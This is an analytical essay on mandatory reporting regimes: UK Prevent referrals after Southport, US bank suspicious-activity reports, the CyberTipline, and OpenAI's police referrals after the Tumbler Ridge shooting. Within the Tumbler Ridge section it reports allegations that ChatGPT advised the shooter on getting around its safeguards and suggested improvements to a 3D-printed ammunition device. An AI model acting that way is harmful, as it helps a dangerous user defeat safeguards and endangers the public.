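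On 17 March 2022, the future Southport attacker went missing from home, and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone. The two probationary constables who dealt with the incident knew very little about his past and did not arrest him. The Southport Inquiry concluded that officers with a reasonable understanding of his history would have arrested him and probably searched his home. There they would have found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a lethal poison, and an al-Qaeda training manual on his computer. Police might not have searched his home, but the case for an arrest does not depend on hindsight, because a boy who carries a knife and says he wants to stab someone needs a serious response even if he never hurts anybody.

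### Nobody in charge of the follow-up

Fulford said his most important conclusion was that no agency took responsibility for the risk. In December 2019, a local police team assumed that Prevent would take the lead once the boy was referred. Prevent closed the case partly because other agencies were already supporting him. A forensic mental health service then closed its case without a structured assessment of the danger he posed to others. At a multi-agency meeting in January 2020, someone suggested that The Acorns School had been left "holding the baby".

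Schools often end up in this position. England's Children's Commissioner found that nearly three in five referrals in 2024–25 came from education. At least 65 percent of the cases referred by schools and colleges went back to education settings when police closed them, and 93 percent of those had never reached a panel. Many of these children presumably needed only a teacher's attention, but a school that reported a child because it could not manage the danger is poorly placed to manage it alone.

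Fulford thought it highly likely that proper arrangements, with reasonable resources, would have prevented the attack. A Channel panel alone might not have been enough, because the boy missed many of the appointments that mental health and youth justice staff arranged, and his father resisted several of the agencies involved. The main benefit of a panel might have been that one group of people would have seen the whole history. Fulford also found that the parents learned in the week before the attack that their son was collecting weapons and still intended to attack someone, and told no agency. He concluded that the attack would not have happened if they had reported this.

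He recommended that the inquiry's second phase consider a single agency or structure to monitor children who pose a high risk of serious harm and to coordinate everyone else's work. The second phase would also consider a risk assessment that schools, police, social workers and health services could share.

### More referrals and a lower threshold

Prevent received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, up from 6,922 a year earlier (UK Parliament, *Prevent Statistics 2025*, 2025). The total for the year to September 2025 was a record 10,293 (Eastern Eye, *Children aged 11 to 15 lead extreme right-wing referrals, data shows*, 2026). In the eight months after the Southport attack, referrals were 34 percent higher than in the same period a year earlier, though the Home Office cautioned against attributing the trend to the attack (Counter Terror Business, *Prevent referrals at record levels*).

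Most Prevent referrals do not lead to support. FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds* reports that an independent commission, which gathered evidence over three years from 2022, found that Channel panels adopted fewer than 10 percent of referrals. The Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026) states that the number adopted has since risen significantly. The commission also found that people make some referrals because community safeguarding and mental health services lack funding and there is nowhere else to send the person.

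Ideology still seems to affect what happens after a referral. Among children referred in 2024–25, 86 percent of those without a clear ideology never reached a Channel discussion, compared with 60 percent of those with one. According to ASIS's *Prevent program referrals*, people with no identified ideology make up 56 percent of all referrals, and 7 percent of them are adopted. For the 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, that works out to about 4,900 people, of whom panels adopted roughly 340. Doubling that rate would add another 340 cases, nearly all of them people who were never going to kill anyone. The reviewer in the Southport case saw this danger and warned against widening Prevent to cover everyone with a complex need.

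The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (November 2026) found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which raised the risk of inconsistent decisions between areas. The auditors saw evidence that Channel helps the people it supports, but thought it inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism. They also found that the Home Office had not done enough to understand or respond to the growing workload, and saw little justification for how much the programme had underspent in recent years.

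## What happens when companies must report: banks and child-abuse material

Britain requires schools and other public bodies to refer people to Prevent. The United States places comparable duties on private companies, which file millions of reports. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and online services must report sexual images of children and some related crimes. Legislators have proposed similar duties for chatbot companies.

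### What banks have to report

Banks' duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a bank must file a bank SAR on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from a crime or that the customer is trying to evade the Act's other requirements. It must also file if the transaction is out of character for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

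Bank software raises alerts, and staff decide which to report. A customer who deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row will probably trigger an alert, because he may be trying to stay under the $10,000 daily threshold above which banks automatically report cash transactions. The deposits may also be innocent, for example if he owns a busy restaurant. The bank sends its report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that keeps a database police and federal agents can search.

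The bank may not tell the customer about the report. This stops it from tipping off a money launderer, but it also stops an innocent customer from correcting a mistake he doesn't know about. In September 2026 regulators reminded banks that the ban covers only the report and anything that would reveal it. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a bank may still ask a customer what a payment is for or where the money came from.

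Banks risk a fine if they fail to report suspicious activity, but not if they report activity that turns out to be legal. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three penalties totaling more than $1.3 billion, including one against TD Bank. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer.

Financial firms filed 4.8 million bank SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. At the 2025 rate, they file as many reports in just over two days as the terrorism SAR network held in October 2012.

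### How often anyone uses a bank SAR

GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations from 2015 through 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports, a category that includes the automatic cash reports. By late 2019, law enforcement agencies had viewed at least 60 percent of all bank SARs, and the FBI told GAO that its software searched every one. These figures are far better than any the terrorism SAR network could produce, but viewing a report doesn't mean an agent learned anything from it.

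*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, comes closer to measuring the value of reports. In it, 19 large banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing more than 640,000 bank SARs in 2017. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of bank SARs led to one. If that rate held for all 19 banks, there was about one inquiry for every 625 alerts.

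The 4 percent figure is close to the 4.6 percent of vetted terrorism SARs that led to an FBI investigation, but a follow-up inquiry may be only a request for documents. The figure can also miss SARs that were used, because an agent can use a bank SAR without contacting the bank. The banks were paying more than 14,000 people to do this work, so their lobby had an interest in showing that much of it was wasted.

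FinCEN reported that in fiscal year 2025, 11.7 percent of the investigations opened by the criminal arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and 89 percent of those filings were bank SARs. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique for the Cato Institute, estimated that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations that year. These figures imply that about 275 of them began with bank SARs, or one for every 17,000 filed. Other agencies also start cases from bank SARs, so the true yield is higher. FinCEN did not say how many investigations the FBI started this way.

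Nobody can make much better estimates than these, because law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) points out that FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which of their reports helped. Without that feedback, banks have little besides the fear of a fine to guide what they report.

### The crying-wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts worked out what that fear does to reporting. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank and a government that both face uncertainty. A transaction is money laundering with probability α. The bank monitors it and sees a signal, either high or low, which is correct with probability δ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the transaction is laundering is then

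after a high signal: β₁ = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

after a low signal: β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

β₀ may be very small, but it is never zero, so the bank can never be sure that a transaction is innocent. It then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether there is a report, and not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves that a transaction was laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine F.

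Suppose that the government uncovers a share I of unreported laundering and that filing a report costs the bank c. The bank gains by reporting whenever

β × I × F > c

where β is β₁ or β₀, depending on the signal. A moderate fine makes this true only after a high signal. A large enough fine makes it true after a low signal as well, and then the bank reports everything.

Suppose 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. Then β₁ is about 8.3 percent and β₀ about 0.11 percent. If a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 5 percent of unreported laundering, any fine between $12,000 and about $890,000 leads the bank to report only the transactions that look suspicious. The table compares a fine in that range with a higher one for 100,000 transactions, assuming the authorities can investigate 1,000 reports and pick them at random.

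| | Fine of $100,000 | Fine of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,800 | 100,000 |
| Laundering transactions reported | 900 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 1% |
| Laundering found by 1,000 investigations | about 83 | about 10 |

The higher fine raises recall from 90 to 100 percent, but the authorities catch about an eighth as much laundering. Reports no longer help them identify laundering, because the chance of laundering is 1 percent with or without a report. This is the extreme form of defensive reporting, which is reporting mainly to avoid blame or penalties, whatever the report's value.

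Takáts concluded from the model that regulators should lower fines and might charge a fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less informative. Surprisingly, fines should also be lower for more harmful crimes. The government investigates those crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to get caught. Raising the fine as well would push the bank into reporting everything.

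The result depends heavily on the assumption that the bank cannot convey how strong its suspicion is. Real bank SARs include a written account of what happened, which agents can search, so heavy fines probably make the reports less informative but not useless.

The evidence is mixed. Takáts observed that after the Patriot Act of 2001, fines and reports in the United States rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. That fits the model, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

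Researchers disagree about Italian banks' reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspected banks reported more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded from data for 2009 to 2012 that Italian banks were probably over-reporting, and that they gave up accuracy to deter launderers.

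Gara and colleagues have the more convincing design, because they could see how individual banks changed, whereas dalla Pellegrina and colleagues had to use their own model to infer how many launderers the banks missed. But an inspection differs from a larger fine because it may teach a bank what to look for, a possibility that Takáts's model leaves out.

### Reports as an archive

In Takáts's model, a report is useful only if it helps the government choose what to investigate. Defenders of bank SARs reply that agents also use them in investigations that are already open. The FBI checks the database every month for reports relevant to its open cases and emails the results to the agents in charge. A SAR that was no help when the bank filed it may therefore become useful months later, after another source gives the FBI a reason to look at the customer.

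The IRS figures support this reply. Only 11.7 percent of the agency's new investigations began with a filing, but in 88.6 percent of all new investigations the main subject already had at least one filing on record. The Marines' report became valuable in Seattle in the same way, and this seems to be normal for bank SARs.

Still, 88.6 percent overstates what the archive adds. The figure includes automatic cash reports, and people whom the IRS suspects of financial crime are likely to have moved large sums. The existence of a filing also doesn't mean that it affected the case. Anthony also argues that once agents suspect someone, they can get a warrant for the bank records, so the government doesn't need to collect reports on millions of other people in advance.

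A warrant only helps if the agent knows which bank to ask, a problem the government can already partly solve. Under a provision of the Patriot Act, FinCEN can send the names of people reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering to nearly 14,000 financial institutions, which check whether they hold accounts for them. In fiscal year 2025, searches for 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 positive responses. These searches can find customers who were not already in the archive.

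The archive argument also doesn't justify collecting everything. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 percent of the automatic cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. They open bank SARs far more often, which suggests that reports are more useful when they rest on a bank employee's judgement than when a dollar threshold triggers them.

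The case for bank reporting is weaker still for terrorism. Reports filed with FinCEN were linked to 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime, but to only 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism. A launderer has to keep using banks, so reports about him accumulate. Someone planning an attack may make only a few small purchases, and reports about them may become useful only after the attack, too late to prevent it.

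### Attempts to cut low-value reports

Treasury officials now share some of the critics' complaints. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* reports that they said the current rules too often measure success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed letting financial firms concentrate on higher-risk areas (FinCEN, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, under which its supervisors would pursue "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones.

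This comes close to what Takáts recommended, because it reduces the penalty a bank can expect for a single missed report. However, the consultancy K2 Integrity noted that the April proposal did not revise the reporting requirements for bank SARs, so a bank would still pay nothing extra for filing a pointless report.

A higher threshold would be simpler. GAO cites a FinCEN estimate that doubling the $5,000 minimum would have cut the number of bank SARs in 2018 by 21 percent. But small sums can matter in terrorism cases. The San Diego taxi driver sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group, which would have been below a $10,000 minimum.

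### The CyberTipline

Online services report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that has run the CyberTipline since 1998. Federal law requires US companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it on their systems. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to online enticement of children and child sex trafficking.

According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the line received 21.3 million reports that year. The public made about 170,000 of them, and companies made the rest. Just over 300 companies reported anything, and five of them supplied more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC's staff and software flagged about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

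Automated matching makes this volume manageable. Analysts check an image at least three times before they add its hash, a digital fingerprint, to a list that companies can use to find copies. More than half of the images companies sent in 2025 were duplicates, and the system can recognise many of those without anyone looking at them again.

The police have trouble deciding which reports to investigate first. Two people may upload the same widely shared image, one because he abuses children and the other because it shocked him. The two reports can look identical unless the company adds information about each user, and companies often add very little. More than 10 percent of company reports in 2025 contained too little information to show where the offence had occurred, so NCMEC could not refer them to a local police force.

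The law requires companies to report but does not specify what a report must contain, so a company can meet its legal duty with a report that nobody can act on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the dating service Grindr filed 111,334 reports in 2025 and that only 4 percent of them included a location, down from 35 percent a year earlier.

NCMEC warns companies whose reports consistently lack detail and publishes the names of the worst. Its list for 2025 has 12 companies, including xAI, Character Technologies and Amazon's AI division. NCMEC says Amazon, Grindr and xAI improved significantly in early 2026. Publicity may have helped, but NCMEC's account does not establish why they improved.

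The new duties also raised the number of reports. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158 percent and reports of child sex trafficking by 323 percent. NCMEC thinks the higher trafficking figure gives a more realistic picture of how many children traffickers exploit online. That may be right, but companies that feared breaking a new law would also have reported more, including weaker cases. To separate the two explanations, NCMEC would need to publish how many of the new reports police had confirmed.

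### Amazon's million false alarms

Reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models and reported every possible match.

The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a senior NCMEC official calling these reports "inactionable". The reports did not include the material's source, so nobody could trace it or have it removed. Amazon replied that it did not have the details an actionable report requires because of how it obtained the data.

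The reports were also nearly all wrong. Amazon later had people review them and found that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 were correct, a precision of 0.4 percent. It retracted the other 1,093,671.

Amazon had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything. Amazon scanned billions of items, so even if the total was only two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged fewer than 0.06 percent of them. Its precision was low partly because abuse material was rare among those items, and terrorism screening has the same base-rate problem.

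For about six months, the public also misunderstood what the reports were about. The CyberTipline form has a single box for "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for several reasons, including abuse images in training data, AI-generated images and written requests for such images. In July 2025 The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, none of which concerned an AI-generated image.

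NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, so its staff could not have checked them. NCMEC did not learn about the false positives until January 2026. Anyone who read the content of a few hundred flagged files would have found the problem within days.

Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues predicted this kind of failure in an earlier study of the reporting system. They expected companies to over-report because the legal and reputational penalties for missing something are so severe. Takáts's model predicts the same for banks.

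Even without Amazon's flawed batch, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate child-abuse material with AI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline for January to June 2026, compared with about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. The increase could reflect more users, better detection, more abuse or greater caution, and OpenAI does not publish how many of its reports proved correct.

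OpenAI says it received 794 government requests for user data of all kinds in the same six months, or one for every 160 reports it sent to NCMEC. The comparison is loose, because police may already have what they need in the report, and many requests will concern other crimes. But it suggests that few of these reports lead investigators to request more data from OpenAI.

### Which system a duty to report AI misuse would resemble

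The two duties have produced similar complaints about volume, but the reports differ in ways that matter for AI.

| | Bank SARs | CyberTipline reports |
|---|---|---|
| Typical subject | A payment with no obvious explanation | An illegal image |
| Reports in the latest year | 4.8 million | 21.3 million |
| What the company knows about the person | A verified name and address | Sometimes only an account |
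| Feedback to companies | Little on whether reports helped | Warnings about missing detail |
| How to recognise a false alarm | Investigate the customer | Look at the image |

The last row is probably the most important. Amazon could find and retract more than a million false reports because a reviewer can usually tell whether a picture is illegal by looking at it. A bank that reports an odd payment often cannot tell whether the report was right by looking at the payment again. Someone has to find out what the customer was doing, and even then the answer may be unclear.

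A duty to report users who seem to be planning violence, or asking for help with a weapon, would mostly resemble the banks' duty. Such a conversation, like an odd payment, may have an innocent explanation, and companies can't match intentions against a list of digital fingerprints as they can with known abuse images. The CyberTipline is a good model only where the content itself is illegal, and AI companies already have to report in those cases.

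In some respects, AI companies would start from a worse position than banks. A bank must verify who its customers are, while an AI company may know only an email address and a payment card. The argument for keeping an archive would also be weaker, because a user may discuss an attack once and then stop, and most of the archive would be private conversations by people who had done nothing wrong. An archive could still help if a relative later called the police about someone whose conversations were in it.

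Takáts's model implies that fines for failing to report should be smallest for the most catastrophic plans, but legislators will be tempted to make them the largest. The invented AI company with a billion users shows how large fines could backfire. Its independent review spared all but about 10,000 of the million harmless users flagged, but it also cleared 90 dangerous ones. If the company were fined for each of those 90 but not for false alarms, it would have good reason to cancel the review and report everyone flagged to the police.

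## OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and referrals to police

In June 2025, a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police, but banned her account instead. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI maintains that no law required it to report her. Her case is the best-known example of an AI company deciding against a referral, which here means telling police about a user without being asked.

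### The banned account and the second one

The Wall Street Journal first reported OpenAI's internal debate, and The Decoder summarises its article in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main events in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company. According to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about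 Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, a news item on the website of Maryland's fusion center (MCAC), OpenAI also said it had considered an alert.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. The ban had left OpenAI knowing less about her, because anyone who looked at the second account would have seen a new user with no history, much as the later Prevent assessments in Southport left out the earlier attack.

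The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar, who was 18, fatally shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI's employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after they learned of the shooting. In the spring Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account.

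Other claims are still allegations. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a California federal court on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. OpenAI's admission that it considered alerting the police is consistent with that account, but also with an ordinary disagreement among reviewers.

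In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards. In November, the magazine reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later suggested improvements. If these reports are right, OpenAI's product helped someone its staff had already judged too dangerous to keep as a user.

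OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had refused her more than 1,800 times and had suggested that she seek professional help more than 500 times. Outsiders may soon be able to judge for themselves, because on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the conversations quoted in the court papers. The two sides are still arguing over the complete logs.

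The figure of 1,800 refusals helps OpenAI's defence because it suggests that the model often behaved as intended, but it reflects less well on the company's monitoring. Software can count refusals without understanding them, and a very high count may be a useful warning sign if few harmless users reach it. OpenAI has not said how many do. It is also unclear how many of the refusals came from the second account. If hundreds did, even a simple counter might have brought her back to a reviewer's attention after the ban.

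### The old threshold and the new one

OpenAI's earlier policy set a high bar for referring users to police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The company said it "may" refer a case to police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer users who threatened only to harm themselves, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. O'Leary similarly justified caution by citing the privacy and security of the vast majority of users, who use the product responsibly.

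Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban. People would not normally call a threat eight months away imminent, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly. The rule itself was perhaps at fault, because it reserved referrals for cases where police would have the least time to act and excluded people who were still moving toward violence. But most false alarms would also come from cases without an imminent threat, since many teenagers write violent stories and very few go on to plan an attack.

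O'Leary's letter describes a looser test, in which reviewers no longer need to know all of an attack's target, means and timing before they refer a user to police, because the user may never mention them. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

The company still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, so it has lowered the standard of evidence more than the level of danger required. It is hard to see how reviewers can judge that violence is imminent without knowing anything about its timing. They presumably infer it from the person's mood, access to weapons or growing fixation, but OpenAI has not published the criteria they use.

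The assurance that OpenAI would now refer Van Rootselaar is also less informative than it sounds, because it is easy to write a rule that covers a case you already know about. The new rule's burden on the police depends on how many other people it flags. OpenAI could count them by applying the new criteria to every account it banned for violence in 2025. The police could look into 50 more referrals but not 50,000, and among that many, the warning about Van Rootselaar might have gone unread.

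If OpenAI's new criteria were in force before the attack on 10 February, rechecking accounts recently banned over violence could have led to a police referral in time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun consulting experts on its criteria "several months ago", but did not say when the new criteria took effect.

### From a flag to a police officer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy published in April, describes how a conversation reaches the police.

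1. Software scans users' content and behaviour. It includes classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known material.
2. A trained reviewer reads what the software flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. For a small subset of cases, investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, with more context and expert help.
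4. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

The April policy drops the word "may" from the last step. OpenAI now says that it notifies the police in such cases, although it still decides which cases qualify.

The second and third stages should remove many false alarms that come from reading one message out of context. But the investigators judge the same words as the first reviewer and may repeat that reviewer's mistakes. Police can gather evidence that OpenAI doesn't have, for example by talking to the user's family or checking whether the user has bought a gun.

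Users can appeal a ban, but the April policy mentions no way to contest a referral to police, and a user who has not been told about a referral cannot contest it. An innocent bank customer is in much the same position when his bank reports him.

The second stage also needs a lot of people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to go through. Sarah, who worked on these messages, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

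The hypothetical AI company with a billion users had about a million flagged accounts after its automated screen. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would review about 100 a day, so reviewing them all once would take 10,000 working days, or about 40 people working for a year. Five minutes is also not long to judge whether someone intends to kill. If flags arrive faster than the team can read them, the order in which they are read matters more than the reviewers' skill, because a warning read a week late may be useless.

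The agency that receives a referral from OpenAI may have to pass it on, as the FBI had to in both of the cases described below. O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would have direct contacts with its police forces. That seems an easy improvement, and it could avoid the kind of hand-off in which the FBI mishandled the January 2018 call about the Parkland gunman.

### The Florida and Brazil cases

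In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she visited. He planned to wait in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the American site Futurism, describes the case.

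OpenAI reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida. Police arrested him. He lost his job, pleaded guilty, and received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

This is close to the ideal referral. He named a victim, a place, a method and a deadline, so the case would probably have met even the old threshold. The police could also ask the woman what he had sent her, which gave them evidence independent of the chats. However, he had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, and his lawyer later said he owned no guns. The threat could still have been serious, but an accurate transcript can contain false statements, and officers who expect three guns will act as if the person is armed.

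The Brazilian case is less settled. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

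The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed and not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious flaw. "Yes, I'd do it tonight" could refer to a real plan or to what a character in a story would do, depending on what the chatbot had asked. The replies would also show whether ChatGPT encouraged him, which OpenAI might prefer not to reveal. The objection is similar to OpenAI's own complaint in California that plaintiffs quote conversations selectively.

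Both men allegedly threatened specific people they knew. Such threats are far more common than plans for mass murder and much easier to check, because police can find the intended victim. OpenAI's precision on them may therefore be fairly good, but we can infer little from these cases about whether it would catch another user like Van Rootselaar, whose chats in June 2025 did not strike the reviewers as describing a credible, imminent plan.

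### Over 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots.

The number is small by the standards of other reporting systems. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it refers roughly one in a million each quarter, or fewer. At that rate it would make about 800 referrals a year. Even if they all went to the FBI, they would equal less than 5 percent of the tip-driven assessments the bureau opens. OpenAI also contacts the police far more often than governments send it emergency requests for user data, of which it counted only 28 in the first half of the year.

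Police can probably cope with this many referrals, but a low count does not show whether the referrals are accurate or how many dangerous users OpenAI misses.

As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not disclose how many users and conversations the referrals were drawn from. There is no public count of the flags its reviewers read or of the referrals that turned out to be mistaken.

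OpenAI linked to two news stories rather than reporting outcomes. One was about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The farmer's case cannot be one of the 200. If he had spent 54 days in custody by 13 August, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter started. He also denies guilt, which makes his case an odd one to present as a success.

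OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It is to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed itself to any particular figures. Examples alone would repeat the weakness of the fusion centers' success stories, because OpenAI would choose them. Anyone who wanted to estimate how well the system works would need something like this:

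| What OpenAI would have to publish | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, reviewed, investigated and referred | How much each stage screens out |
| Time from flag to review, and from review to referral | Whether warnings arrive soon enough to help |
| What police found in each case, including cases with no reply | Upper and lower limits for precision |
| What happened to people who posed no threat | The cost of a false alarm |
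| Known attackers who had used ChatGPT, and whether OpenAI had flagged them | A rough idea of recall |

The third row is the hardest to fill, since police do not always tell a company what they found. But partial answers would still be useful. Suppose OpenAI made 200 referrals and heard back about 120, and in 60 of those the police confirmed a real threat. Precision would then lie between

60 / 200 = 30 percent

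if none of the 80 unanswered referrals concerned a real threat, and

(60 + 80) / 200 = 70 percent

if all of them did. OpenAI could be tempted to divide 60 by 120 and announce a precision of 50 percent. That would assume that the silent cases resemble the others, but police may be less likely to write back when they have found nothing.

Arrests are a poor measure of confirmed threats, because an arrest may rest only on the chats that OpenAI supplied. A better measure would be the number of cases in which police found evidence from another source, such as a weapon or a victim who had already received threats.

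For the last row, OpenAI can search its records whenever police name an attacker, as it did after Tumbler Ridge. The row could also include the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman has sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned. A full list of such cases, with the date of any earlier flag, would show whether misses like the one in Van Rootselaar's case are rare or typical.

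### Should companies have a duty to warn?

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia wants damages to help pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

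The families have a strong case on the facts. OpenAI's software had found the account, its staff had read the conversations, and some of them were worried enough to discuss calling the police. Perhaps nobody else had seen what she wrote. A phone call would have taken the company little effort, and it could have given the RCMP a reason to check their own records and speak to her family, though nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack.

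The province can also argue that a voluntary policy leaves the public dependent on a company that can change its threshold at any time and need not explain a decision not to report. Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, said that even after the killings the company would not give the provincial government the shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

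OpenAI responds that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court established that duty in the 1970s in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go, but nobody warned the woman.

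The comparison with therapists is imperfect in ways that help OpenAI, because a therapist knows her patient and can ask what he meant, and OpenAI's reviewers can only read a stranger's words. But therapists also depend on confidentiality and are still legally expected to break it when a life is at risk, so OpenAI can't easily argue that its conversations deserve more protection than therapy.

A duty copied from *Tarasoff* would fit the Florida case well, because there was an obvious person to warn, but it might not have covered Van Rootselaar if her chats in June 2025 named no victim. To cover such a case, lawmakers would need to require reports on people who seem dangerous in general, and the evidence from terrorism SARs suggests that vague categories like this produce the most false alarms.

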